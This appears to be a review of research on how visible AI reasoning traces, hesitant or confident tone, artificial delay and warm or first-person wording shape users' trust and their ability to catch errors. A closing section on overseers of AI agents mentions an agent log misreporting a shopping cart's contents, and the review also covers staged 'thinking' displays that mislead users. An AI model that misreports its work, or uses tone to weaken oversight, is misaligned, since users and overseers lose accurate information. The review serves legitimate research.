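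| What participants saw | Accuracy (%) | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8 | 60.9 | 53.3 | 7.6 |
| Raw trace | 60.4 | 76.0 | 55.2 | 20.8 |
| Summary | 56.2 | 64.6 | 52.2 | 12.4 |
| One-sided explanation | 58.3 | 75.0 | 58.4 | 16.6 |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4 | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |

The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and acceptance of wrong answers by only 2. A trace that was purely persuasive would have raised both about equally. (The paper also reports acceptance of wrong answers directly, with slightly different results. By that count it was 54.2% with the answer alone and 54.0% with the trace, so the trace didn't raise it at all.)

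Palod and colleagues favor the arguments for and against, which they describe as the only condition in which people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone. In their own figures, however, the summary did both too, though by smaller margins. The raw trace produced the same accuracy and the same gap as the arguments for and against, but people who read the arguments accepted fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones than people who read the raw trace.

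The study gives some evidence that traces persuade people, but its sample is too small to establish whether they are informative. Each condition has about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. If every judgment were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the trace's effect would run from about 2 to 28 points for right answers, and from about −12 to +16 for wrong ones. The true intervals are probably wider, since each person made eight judgments. The 13-point difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance, as could the 6-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers when people read both sides.

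Another result from the same study better supports the researchers' phrase. After judging each answer, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached it. Combining the published figures for the raw trace shows that when participants found the trace helpful, they accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones. When they didn't, they accepted about 53% and 22%. Traces that made sense to people were therefore highly persuasive but barely helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, while a trace that didn't make sense may have served as a warning. However, some participants may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

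Participants' prior knowledge may also matter. Among those who said they couldn't solve the problem, accuracy was 58.9% with the trace and 46.7% without it. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, it was 63.6% with the trace and 80.0% without it. These groups are smaller still, but the reversal shows why averaging experts and novices together could hide opposite effects.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested explanations on a larger sample. Each of their 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Its responses came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

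| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 |

In the first row, participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Without sources, explanations increased acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5. As with the traces, the larger increase for right answers could be due to chance, since the researchers report no statistically reliable difference between the two increases.

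Sources had a clearly different effect. When shown without an explanation, they raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. An informative aid should have this effect, but these links were genuine and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every chatbot's citations. Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Participants rejected 37.0% of wrong answers when they clicked and 24.2% when they didn't, though those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

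The researchers in this experiment produced the explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend and asking why it was correct, so the texts are not reasoning traces and are most similar to Palod and colleagues' one-sided explanations. Readers may not notice the difference. In an earlier part of the Kim, Vaughan and colleagues study, nine of 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT took its responses to describe, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. Palod and colleagues' participants said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, against 56.5% for the raw trace, even though a different model had written the explanation after being told the answer.

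### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

In the experiments so far, participants mostly had no important information that the model lacked, but people at work often have such information. A manager who has interviewed a candidate knows things that aren't on the CV, and ought to overrule an AI recommendation that doesn't take them into account. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing the AI's reasoning makes people less likely to overrule it in such cases.

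The 752 participants acted as hiring managers, first studying ten past decisions and then judging 40 candidates. For each candidate, they made an initial decision, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision, initial or final. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the model had the same two ratings, for education and experience. In the last 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the model didn't have it. The formula that generated the correct decisions gave personality fit the largest weight, 1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education.

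A third of the participants saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". Another third read one paragraph of reasoning, and the rest read three lines of argument.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information (%) | 88.7 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Agreement with the AI, participant knows more (%) | 77.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

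Agreement with the AI is a measure of reliance, though the paper calls it "trust". Showing the reasoning raised agreement by about four points in the rounds where participants knew more than the model. The reason for the increase isn't obvious, since participants knew what the model was missing and had already made their own decision.

The experiment shows that visible reasoning can make people underuse what they know, but "crowds out" is a strong description of the result. People who saw the reasoning still got 82% to 89% of the benefit that the others got from the extra information. Some of the shortfall may come from a higher starting point, because the reasoning had modestly improved their decisions in the first 20 rounds, when deferring to the model was usually sensible.

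Agreement was nearly the same with one paragraph of reasoning as with three. Fernandes and colleagues likewise found nearly equal trust in full traces and summaries. A company therefore can't assume that a shorter trace will be less persuasive.

Participants read a rewritten version of the model's reasoning instead of the raw trace. For the extensive version, Chen, Gao and Liang asked a language model to turn Gemini's reasoning into three reasons for the final decision, written in the first person "as if you are figuring things out in the moment". One result begins "When I look at our past hiring decisions, I notice a clear case". The prompt for the brief version ruled out a conclusion that sounded undecided. Participants therefore read a human-sounding case for one side, with the false starts removed. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the human voice from that of the arguments,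 and a raw trace with visible doubts might have had a different effect.

### Finding the mistake

A trace can help a skeptical reader only if she can notice its errors. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found some evidence that people notice contradictions. Three of their twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

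The contradictions arose on three particular questions, so people might have doubted those answers anyway. It may be more striking that participants still accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time, even though these explanations had fewer than 180 words and needed no special knowledge. Contradictions would presumably be harder to find in a trace of several thousand words, and harder to interpret, because every self-correction contradicts an earlier line. A reader who took all contradictions as warnings would distrust a model for fixing its mistakes.

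The format of the reasoning may affect how easily people find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 participants compare six formats, all produced by GPT-5:

- a direct answer with no reasoning
- a plain chain of thought, written step by step
- a chain of thought with a score showing how often repeated attempts agreed
- a plan followed by its execution
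- a series of smaller subproblems
- a general template applied to the problem

The problems covered arithmetic, logic and factual questions that require combining several pieces of information. The researchers used only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 solved in all six formats, so that the correctness of the answer would not affect the comparison. They then inserted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some of the traces, which produced 42 flawed traces. Participants had to find the faulty step and say what kind of error it was.

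Participants preferred the plans and the subproblems, but they were better at finding errors in the plain chain of thought. The formats they preferred also led to more false reports of errors, and to high trust with little willingness to check. Lim and colleagues suggest that visible structure can make reasoning seem easier to evaluate than it is. This fits Palod and colleagues' finding that people were worst at telling right answers from wrong ones when they thought the trace had helped them.

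The advantage of the plain chain of thought may not extend to a reasoning model's raw trace. Lim and colleagues' traces averaged about four steps, each flawed trace had exactly one error, and GPT-5 could reliably solve the problems. A raw trace may contain hundreds of steps, including abandoned attempts and mistakes that the model later fixes, which makes finding the one error that matters a different task.

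### Outside the laboratory

Researchers ask experiment participants to judge answers, but chatbot users usually decide for themselves whether to question one. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 chatbot responses and the user's next message after each. The conversations came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared chats with several chatbots, and WildChat, a collection from ChatGPT users who agreed to take part.

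In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked. A language model classified each reply as *checking* if the user asked for evidence or confirmation (such as "Are you sure?"), *challenging* if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction, and *accepting* if the user carried on without doing either. Users checked or challenged in 28.7% of cases.

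When the record of a response included a reasoning trace, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 1.28 times as high as when it didn't (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 1.33), after adjusting for the model, the topic, the length of the response and its position in the conversation. The ratio of checks to acceptances was 1.21 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.90 to 1.63, so there may have been no difference. Suppose that, without a trace, 70 of 100 users accept an answer, 15 check it and 15 challenge it. Applying both ratios would change those numbers to about 65, 17 and 18.

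This seems to conflict with the experiments, in which visible reasoning made people accept more answers. But Biswas and Lin didn't control who saw a trace. People may choose reasoning models for harder questions, which produce more wrong answers and therefore more objections. The adjustment for topic uses only the first message of each conversation, so it can't fully account for difficulty. Users also may not have read the recorded traces, since many chatbots hide the reasoning unless the user opens it.

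The data also can't show whether users relied on the answers appropriately, because nobody recorded which answers were right. A challenge might catch a real error or reject a correct answer. A user who accepted an answer in the chat may have checked it elsewhere, and the data leave out anyone who followed bad advice and never wrote back. Sorting the replies also introduced some error. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of a sample of replies labelled as checks and 92% of those labelled as challenges, but no one measured how many checks and challenges the labelling model missed.

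In ShareChat, traces were associated with challenging more than checking, but in WildChat they were associated with checking more than challenging. The two collections cover different users and models and store traces differently, so it would be premature to generalize about how users respond to visible reasoning.

Differences between conversations were much larger. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five exchanges of the relevant kind, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. The opening topic, type of request and position in the conversation predicted the next reply better than features of the response such as traces and links, though neither set of predictors was much better than guessing. Based on their participants' descriptions, Fernandes and colleagues similarly suggest that whether someone compares the model's reasoning with their own depends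 as much on the person as on the interface.

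## Separating the effect of tone from the effect of content

Most experiments on visible reasoning compare people who see a reasoning trace with people who don't, so any difference could come from the trace's arguments, length or tone. To isolate tone, researchers have to change the wording while keeping the answer and the reasoning the same. This is difficult because a phrase like "I'm not sure" conveys both a tone and a claim about how likely the answer is to be right.

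### One confident or hesitant sentence

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied the tone of step-by-step reasoning by changing a single sentence. They gave each of 68 participants six answers to simple factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each answer came with a few lines of reasoning that the researchers had prepared in advance, half of them with a deliberate error. The reasoning ended with a confident sentence (such as "I am confident in my reasoning"), a hesitant one ("I am not fully sure about my thinking process"), or no added sentence. Every participant saw all six combinations of correctness and tone.

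| | Confident sentence | No sentence | Hesitant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted (%) | 96 | 91 | 84 |
| Trust in the information (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.75 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.76 | 3.55 |
| Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | 5.96 | 5.59 | 5.31 |

Acceptance differed by 12 points between the confident and hesitant sentences. An error in the reasoning had a smaller effect, lowering acceptance from 94% to 86%. Each figure in the first row comes from 136 judgments, two per participant. A rough calculation that treats those judgments as independent suggests that the 12-point gap is well beyond what chance would produce, but that the gap between either sentence and no sentence is not.

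The researchers added the sentence to sound and flawed reasoning equally often, so it carried no information about the quality of the reasoning. Participants couldn't have known that, and outside an experiment a hesitant system might well be wrong more often.

In the researchers' published example, the flawed reasoning puts Miami in California but still correctly concludes that the city isn't on the West Coast. If the other questions worked the same way, every rejection of an answer was a mistake, and the hesitant sentence raised the mistake rate from 9% to 16%. The experiment therefore can't show whether hesitation protects people from wrong answers.

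*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested expressions of uncertainty in a language model's answers. First-person hedges made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, but more accurate. An exploratory analysis traced the gain in accuracy to people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

The same reaction could produce both results. If a hesitant sentence lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, people's accuracy falls when most answers are right and rises when most are wrong. Hesitation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often with wrong answers or prompts people to check.

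How often people rely on an answer depends heavily on the exact phrase that introduces it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 ratings per phrase. Chance could therefore easily explain the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", but not the difference between 4% and 96%.

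### Trusting the answer less and the system more

Several participants in Sun and colleagues' study wrote that they valued explicit statements of uncertainty, even though the hesitant sentence lowered trust ratings. Participants also wrote that they appreciated seeing the AI correct itself.

These reactions are compatible because trusting an answer and thinking its source honest are different judgments. Suppose a pharmacist tells a customer, "I'm not certain these two are safe together, so let me check." The customer now has less reason to take the tablets on her word, but he thinks she is more honest because she admitted she wasn't sure. His opinion of her honesty may matter more on his next visit, when she says she is certain.

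The ratings don't confirm this explanation, though. Sun and colleagues didn't measure perceived honesty, and the hesitant sentence lowered trust in both the answer and the system as a whole. They also didn't deliberately vary self-correction. Comments praising self-correction show what people think they would like, which may differ from how they would react.

Some of the flawed reasoning may even have looked like a botched self-correction. The Miami text places the city in California, then switches to the right coast without mentioning the mistake. Participants complained about reasoning that seemed inconsistent with the answer. Perhaps people give credit for a correction when the mistake is acknowledged, but see an unacknowledged one as confusion.

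*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) tested self-correction more directly, in conversation. In the study, 120 people chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and then gave them false health information, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, the participants received a correction from a web page, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or Drew itself.

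On a seven-point scale, people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 when Drew made the correction, 4.79 when Dr. Kerry did and 4.76 when the web page did. Ratings of Drew's expertise followed the same pattern. The three corrections were about equally good at changing people's minds about the false claim. Several people saw the self-correction as a sign of honesty, and one wrote that Drew's willingness to check his own statements "makes him appear more honest". The paper's test statistics imply that its analysis covers about 102 of the 120 participants.

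Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction preserved Drew's credibility, but they did not include a group in which Drew made no mistake or collect ratings before the mistake. So self-correction may have raised trust, or it may have lowered it less than exposure by someone else did. They cite earlier work by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people saw agents that corrected themselves as more capable than agents that made no errors. That work involved practical tasks with no prior rapport.

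A correction in a reasoning trace also comes earlier than it did for Drew's users, who had already heard the false claim as an answer and rated how much they believed it. Someone reading a trace sees the mistake and the correction together, before or alongside the final answer, so there is less to apologise for. But readers may start to wonder what else went wrong. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display real traces, some participants reported more doubt after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitations. Most of the others reported the opposite, and linked their trust to understanding how the model had reached its result.

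### "Um" and "hmm"

A bare "hmm" doesn't necessarily express doubt about the answer. Studies of speech and typing come closer to testing this kind of hesitation than studies that add a sentence about uncertainty.

In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025), people played an online game with a speech agent, taking turns to name pictures and to find the picture the other had named. The agent spoke fluently with 30 of the 56 people in the analysis, and with the other 26 it said "uh, um" before naming a picture. People rated the two agents similarly for competence and dependability before the game. Afterwards, the fluent agent's ratings had fallen, while the hesitant agent's had hardly changed. The hesitations made no reliable difference to how human the agent seemed.

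So "um" protected the agent's reputation for competence, whereas "I am not fully sure" lowered trust. This may be because "um" before "hammer" suggests that the agent is searching for the word, not that it doubts the picture shows a hammer. The participants also received no feedback on their choices in the game, so they had little else to judge the agent by.

Listeners may take hesitation as a sign that the speaker is thinking, even when someone has added it deliberately. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested recordings of the kind a phone scammer might use. Listeners cited "umm" and "hmm" as signs of a real person, and didn't distinguish natural hesitations from ones the researchers had built into synthetic speech. Most listeners judged six of the eight AI clips to be human, and five of the eight human clips to be AI. The study didn't measure whether listeners would follow the speaker's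 advice.

In *Beyond Words*, Zhou and Hu (2024) tested hesitation and self-correction in text using three chatbots that ran on the same language model but appeared to type differently. One typed quickly without interruption, another paused, and the third paused and edited what it had typed. The software chose the edits at random, such as swapping a word for a synonym, so most of them corrected nothing.

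Even so, people gave the editing chatbot an average of 3.82 out of 5 for competence, compared with 3.45 for the uninterrupted one. The chatbot that only paused scored lowest for naturalness and human-likeness. Six people liked the editing chatbot best, three the uninterrupted one, and two the one that only paused. But the analysis covers just 11 people, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The participants didn't know whether they were chatting with a person, so they might have reacted differently to a system they knew to be an AI.

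### Caring and expert "thinking"

In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of tone using a display that resembles the "thinking" panels of commercial chatbots. They asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and, separately, about a situation that had upset them. For two of the three groups, a panel displayed the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds before the advice appeared. One of these groups read caring text, such as "I aim to provide the user with a safe and supportive environment". The other read text that promised expert guidance and evidence-based strategies. The third group saw no panel.

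The researchers generated the displayed thinking and the advice with separate prompts, so the thinking did not produce the advice. For the thinking, they asked GPT-4o to state the chatbot's values and intentions without describing the reply itself. For the advice, they used the same prompt in all three groups.

| | Caring text | Expert text | No panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
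| Emotional responsiveness (0 to 100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |

Compared with no panel, caring text made the chatbot seem warmer, and expert text raised its combined score for understanding and trust. Three of the four questions behind that score ask whether the chatbot understood the user and only one asks about trust, so the increase is weaker evidence of trust than the score's name suggests. The differences in competence could be due to chance.

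Comparisons with the people who saw no panel don't isolate the effect of wording, because those people also had nothing to read and no five-second wait. Comparing the caring text with the expert text avoids this problem, but the evidence from that comparison is weaker. The paper reports a statistically significant difference between the two texts only for emotional responsiveness, and that result was barely significant (p = 0.047).

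In their comments, some participants drew false conclusions about the advice from the text they had read. One who read the expert text took it to confirm that the chatbot's information "was based on what it considered reliable sources". Another, who read the caring text, thought the chatbot "was deliberating my circumstances". The same prompt produced everyone's advice, so it was not better sourced or more considerate for the people who read these texts.

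Other participants found the caring text patronizing or fake, and people in both groups were disappointed when the advice was more basic than the panel had led them to expect. Warmth may also do more harm once users learn of an error. After Dr. Kerry corrected Drew, one of Sen and Lee's participants decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

Cox and colleagues asked people how willing they were to follow the advice but didn't measure whether they followed it, so the experiment provides little evidence about reliance. Their panel also differs from a raw trace, which the model uses as part of the input for its answer. But a user who sees a few reflective sentences above a reply can't tell which kind of text she is reading.

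### Artificial delay

The five-second wait in Cox and colleagues' experiment may have had an effect of its own. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) studied waiting by itself in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. They gave 240 people three writing or advice tasks to do with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. The software delayed the start of every response until 2, 9 or 20 seconds after the request. During the wait, participants saw only a pulsing cursor, with no "thinking" label or reasoning text.

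On a seven-point scale, people rated the responses' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. They rated usefulness highest after the 9-second wait (6.44, compared with 6.19 after 2 seconds). The delay had no statistically significant effect on trust in the information, and it didn't change how often people sent requests or copied the output. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% interpreted it as the AI thinking or processing, and about 45% said it had little or no effect on them.

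The differences in thoughtfulness are about a third of a point, and two features of the study make them somewhat less certain. The researchers excluded 63 people whose typical wait ran more than 20% over its target. That limit was 0.4 seconds for the 2-second delay and 4 seconds for the 20-second delay, so the exclusions probably affected the groups unequally. The texts also differed between participants because the model responded live to whatever each person typed, although Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* describes the content as identical.

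Delay may matter less when there is something to read. Sun and colleagues also varied when the reasoning appeared. Some participants saw it with the answer, some after a short delay, and others had to press a button to see it. The timing made no significant difference to trust or acceptance.

Even a small effect raises an ethical question, because a company could slow its chatbot down to make the replies seem more carefully thought out. The technology writer Mike Elgan (2026), in *AI researchers want AI to fake "thinking"*, objects that this exploits a false belief. People assume a slow reply took more thought, as they would with a person, but the delay in the experiment had nothing to do with the question or the answer. Elgan thinks researchers who discover such a belief should correct it. He also worries that people who see a chatbot as a kind of person may become attached to it, which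 would benefit the company that runs it.

Elgan's subtitle says slow responses are meant to make people trust the answer more, but the experiment didn't find that effect. His objection still holds despite this mistake, because making a reply seem more thoughtful than it is is misleading even if trust doesn't increase. Tan and colleagues partly agree. They suggest that designers might deliberately pace responses, but warn that staged hesitation can deceive, and recommend explaining deliberate pacing to users or giving them control over it.

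They defend delay on the grounds that a pause can give people time to reflect, but a pause can do that without creating a false impression. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) includes a design of each kind. When a user's trust is too low, the system displays a message saying that the AI is reasoning more deeply, although it isn't. When her trust is too high, the system shows her the AI's answer and makes her wait ten seconds before she decides. Elgan's objection applies fully to the false message but hardly at all to the wait, because the wait doesn't give the user a false belief about the machine.

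Telling users that a delay is artificial would probably separate the two benefits. Users who know this can still use the time to think, but have no reason to consider the reply more thoughtful. If a designer expects the delay to stop working once users know about it, it probably works by deceiving them.

### "I", warmth and competence

Reasoning traces often use "I", and DeepSeek deliberately trained its public model to do so. The largest test of first-person wording predates reasoning models. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024), 2,165 Americans used an imitation language model that called itself either "I" or "the system". People rated its information as more accurate and less risky when it used "I", but only in one of the contexts tested. Adding a voice to the text had a more general effect, making the system seem more human and its information seem more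 accurate.

First-person wording may also make doubt more persuasive. In Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment, "I'm not sure, but" clearly lowered agreement, while "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. This doesn't establish that the phrases differ in their effects, because even a small difference can leave one result significant and the other not. The phrases also differ in meaning, since "it's not clear" suggests that perhaps nobody knows, not just this system.

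A system can seem more human without seeming much more trustworthy. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people chatted with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers prompted the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale and trust by 0.6. Medium warmth had about the same effect as maximal warmth. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points and had no significant effect on human-likeness.

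For the other 57 people, the researchers varied cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Both made the chatbot seem more human, but only cognitive empathy raised trust, by about half a point. If the same holds for traces, a line like "She must be nervous" might raise trust more than one in which the model claims to be nervous for her.

Kadambi and colleagues changed content as well as tone. A chatbot instructed to show minimal competence gives worse answers, so people had good reason to trust it less. The warmth instructions also covered both the content and the style of the replies. Cox and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of the effect of tone alone, and its results were similar. People who read the expert text described the chatbot as "robotic" or compared it to a textbook, yet that text received the highest score for understanding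 and trust.

These findings may not hold in other cultures. Cohn et al., Cox et al. and Tan et al. all recruited participants in the United States, and Kadambi et al.'s participants were mostly students in Los Angeles, with an average age of 21. Tan et al. cite evidence that cultural norms and digital literacy affect how people experience a wait. Reactions to hesitation could vary even more, since the same "hmm" might come across as modest in one culture and incompetent in another.

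### An experiment on "wait" and "hmm"

No published experiment seems to have varied only "wait", "hmm" and the wording of self-corrections in a real reasoning trace. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) is a good model for one. It swapped individual words to produce hedged, neutral and confident versions of explanations, assigned the versions at random regardless of whether the explanation contained an error, and checked that the swaps hadn't changed things like length. But replacing "definitely" with "might" also changes how likely the claims sound, so an experiment on hesitation alone would have to leave such words unchanged.

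It could work like this:

1. Find questions that an open-weight model answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, and keep one trace of each kind. Right and wrong answers then come from equally hard questions.
2. Rewrite every trace in a hesitant, a neutral and a confident tone.
3. Randomly assign each participant to one tone, and show her an equal number of right and wrong answers, never using the same question twice.
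4. Ask her to accept or reject each answer, and pay her for correct judgments.
5. At the end, ask her how honest and how reliable she thinks the system is.

Participants should see only one tone each, because they can't sensibly rate the honesty of a system that is hesitant on one question and brash on the next. The text should also appear at the same speed in every condition, so that waiting time doesn't add another cue.

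Suppose a commuter asks whether to buy an £84 monthly pass or pay £3.50 for each trip, given that she goes to the office on 11 days. An invented, much shortened trace could differ in just three words:

| Tone | Calculation | Self-correction | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | **Hmm,** 11 × £3.50 is £38.50. | **Wait,** it's 22 trips, not 11, because she also has to get home. | **Hmm,** 22 × £3.50 is £77, so single tickets are cheaper. |
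| Neutral | **First,** 11 × £3.50 is £38.50. | **Next,** it's 22 trips, not 11, because she also has to get home. | **Then,** 22 × £3.50 is £77, so single tickets are cheaper. |
| Confident | **Sure,** 11 × £3.50 is £38.50. | **Right,** it's 22 trips, not 11, because she also has to get home. | **Yes,** 22 × £3.50 is £77, so single tickets are cheaper. |

In the trace with the wrong answer, the model gets £87 for the last multiplication and recommends the pass. All six versions contain the same correction from 11 trips to 22, so the experiment would test the effect of the correction's tone. To test whether people give the model credit for correcting itself at all, the researchers would need another version that starts with 22 trips. That version would be shorter and leave out the initial mistake, so they should analyse it separately.

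Researchers need separate questions to measure perceived honesty, such as how strongly participants agree that "this system would tell me if it wasn't sure" and "this system doesn't hide its mistakes". A question about how often the system is right would measure trust in its reliability instead. Because the researchers assign the tone at random, any effect of tone on perceived honesty would not reflect a real difference in the system's honesty.

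Reliance may not change when reported trust does. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people answered research questions with an interface that set out the evidence for a language model's claims. They reported less trust in the model than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it didn't change significantly. The researchers note that time pressure may have kept some people from acting on their doubts.

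The most worrying result would be that hesitant traces both make the system seem more honest and lead people to accept more wrong answers. If hesitation lowered acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, it would make people more cautious but no better at telling them apart. If it mainly lowered acceptance of wrong answers, then "wait" would probably be prompting people to check the next line, which would be a good reason to leave the word in the traces.

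To plan the size of the experiment, suppose people accept 50% of wrong answers with a neutral trace and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60% with a hesitant one. The number of judgments needed in each condition is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.6. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size, z₂ is 0.84. This gives

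n = 2.80² × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 = 7.84 × 49 ≈ 384.2

so each condition needs about 385 independent judgments of wrong answers. A rise of 5 points instead of 10 would take about 1,560. Palod and colleagues' sample was large enough to reliably detect only a rise of about 19 points.

Judgments from one person aren't independent, because some people accept nearly everything. If each participant judges m wrong answers, and judgments by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the required number of judgments is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four wrong answers each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6. Each tone would then need 616 judgments from 154 people, so all three would need 462 people. The questions should come from a large pool, or the result might depend on a few unusual traces.

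Those numbers are enough for one comparison chosen in advance, such as hesitant against neutral. Comparing every pair of tones, with a standard correction for multiple tests, would raise the 385 to about 513. Showing that tone affects how well people tell right answers from wrong ones would take even more data. If people accept 75% of right answers in either tone, but a hesitant tone raises their acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, detecting that difference in tone's effect would take about 680 independent judgments of each kind of answer per tone.

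## Testing whether tone misleads overseers

A chatbot user usually has to decide whether to accept one answer. An overseer looks for faults, often in thousands of runs by the same system, and most of those runs contain none. If 1 run in 100 is faulty, an overseer who approves everything is right 99% of the time but catches no faults. A false alarm may waste ten minutes of an engineer's time, but a missed fault could mean that a customer's data is lost. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, therefore argues that the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches matters most for safety, as long as false alarms aren't too common.

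Even if a tone has little effect on how much people trust a system, it could weaken oversight by making them slightly less inclined to look for errors. Overseers can't avoid this problem by reviewing only outputs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that such reviews don't reliably catch agents' errors, and that developers can't test every possible sequence of actions before release.

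### How people check an agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the hidden defects and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

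Written reasoning doesn't necessarily help overseers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of a web-browsing agent that displays its reasoning and actions. In the first study, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in 16 of 31 attempts. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

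When participants in the later studies mistook a wrong answer for a right one, they often justified it by saying the agent's process was "reasonable". The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. With 12 people per study, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

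Neither study varied tone, but both suggest why it might matter, since people who skim a long record have to judge it by something other than the details. Skimming also seems to be normal. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb rather than full review.

### Confident wording and missed errors

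*Critical or Compliant?*, by Park, Deng and colleagues, is the most direct test of how tone affects people looking for faults. GPT-4V wrote sound reasoning about whether the behaviour in 400 scenarios, each a picture with a short description, was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of these traces intact and put one error into each of the others by removing a necessary step, introducing a self-contradiction, or adding a detail found in neither the picture nor the description. They then showed each of 800 American crowd workers a single trace.

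They also gave each trace hedged (e.g. "might"), neutral or confident (e.g. "definitely") wording at random. Every scenario appeared with two verdicts, one that matched the label in a published benchmark and one that didn't. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

| | Flagged as containing an error (%) | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
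|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of trace** | | | |
| Sound | 15.5 | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 3.38 | 2.22 |
| **Wording** | | | |
| Hedged | 50.4 | 3.70 | 2.56 |
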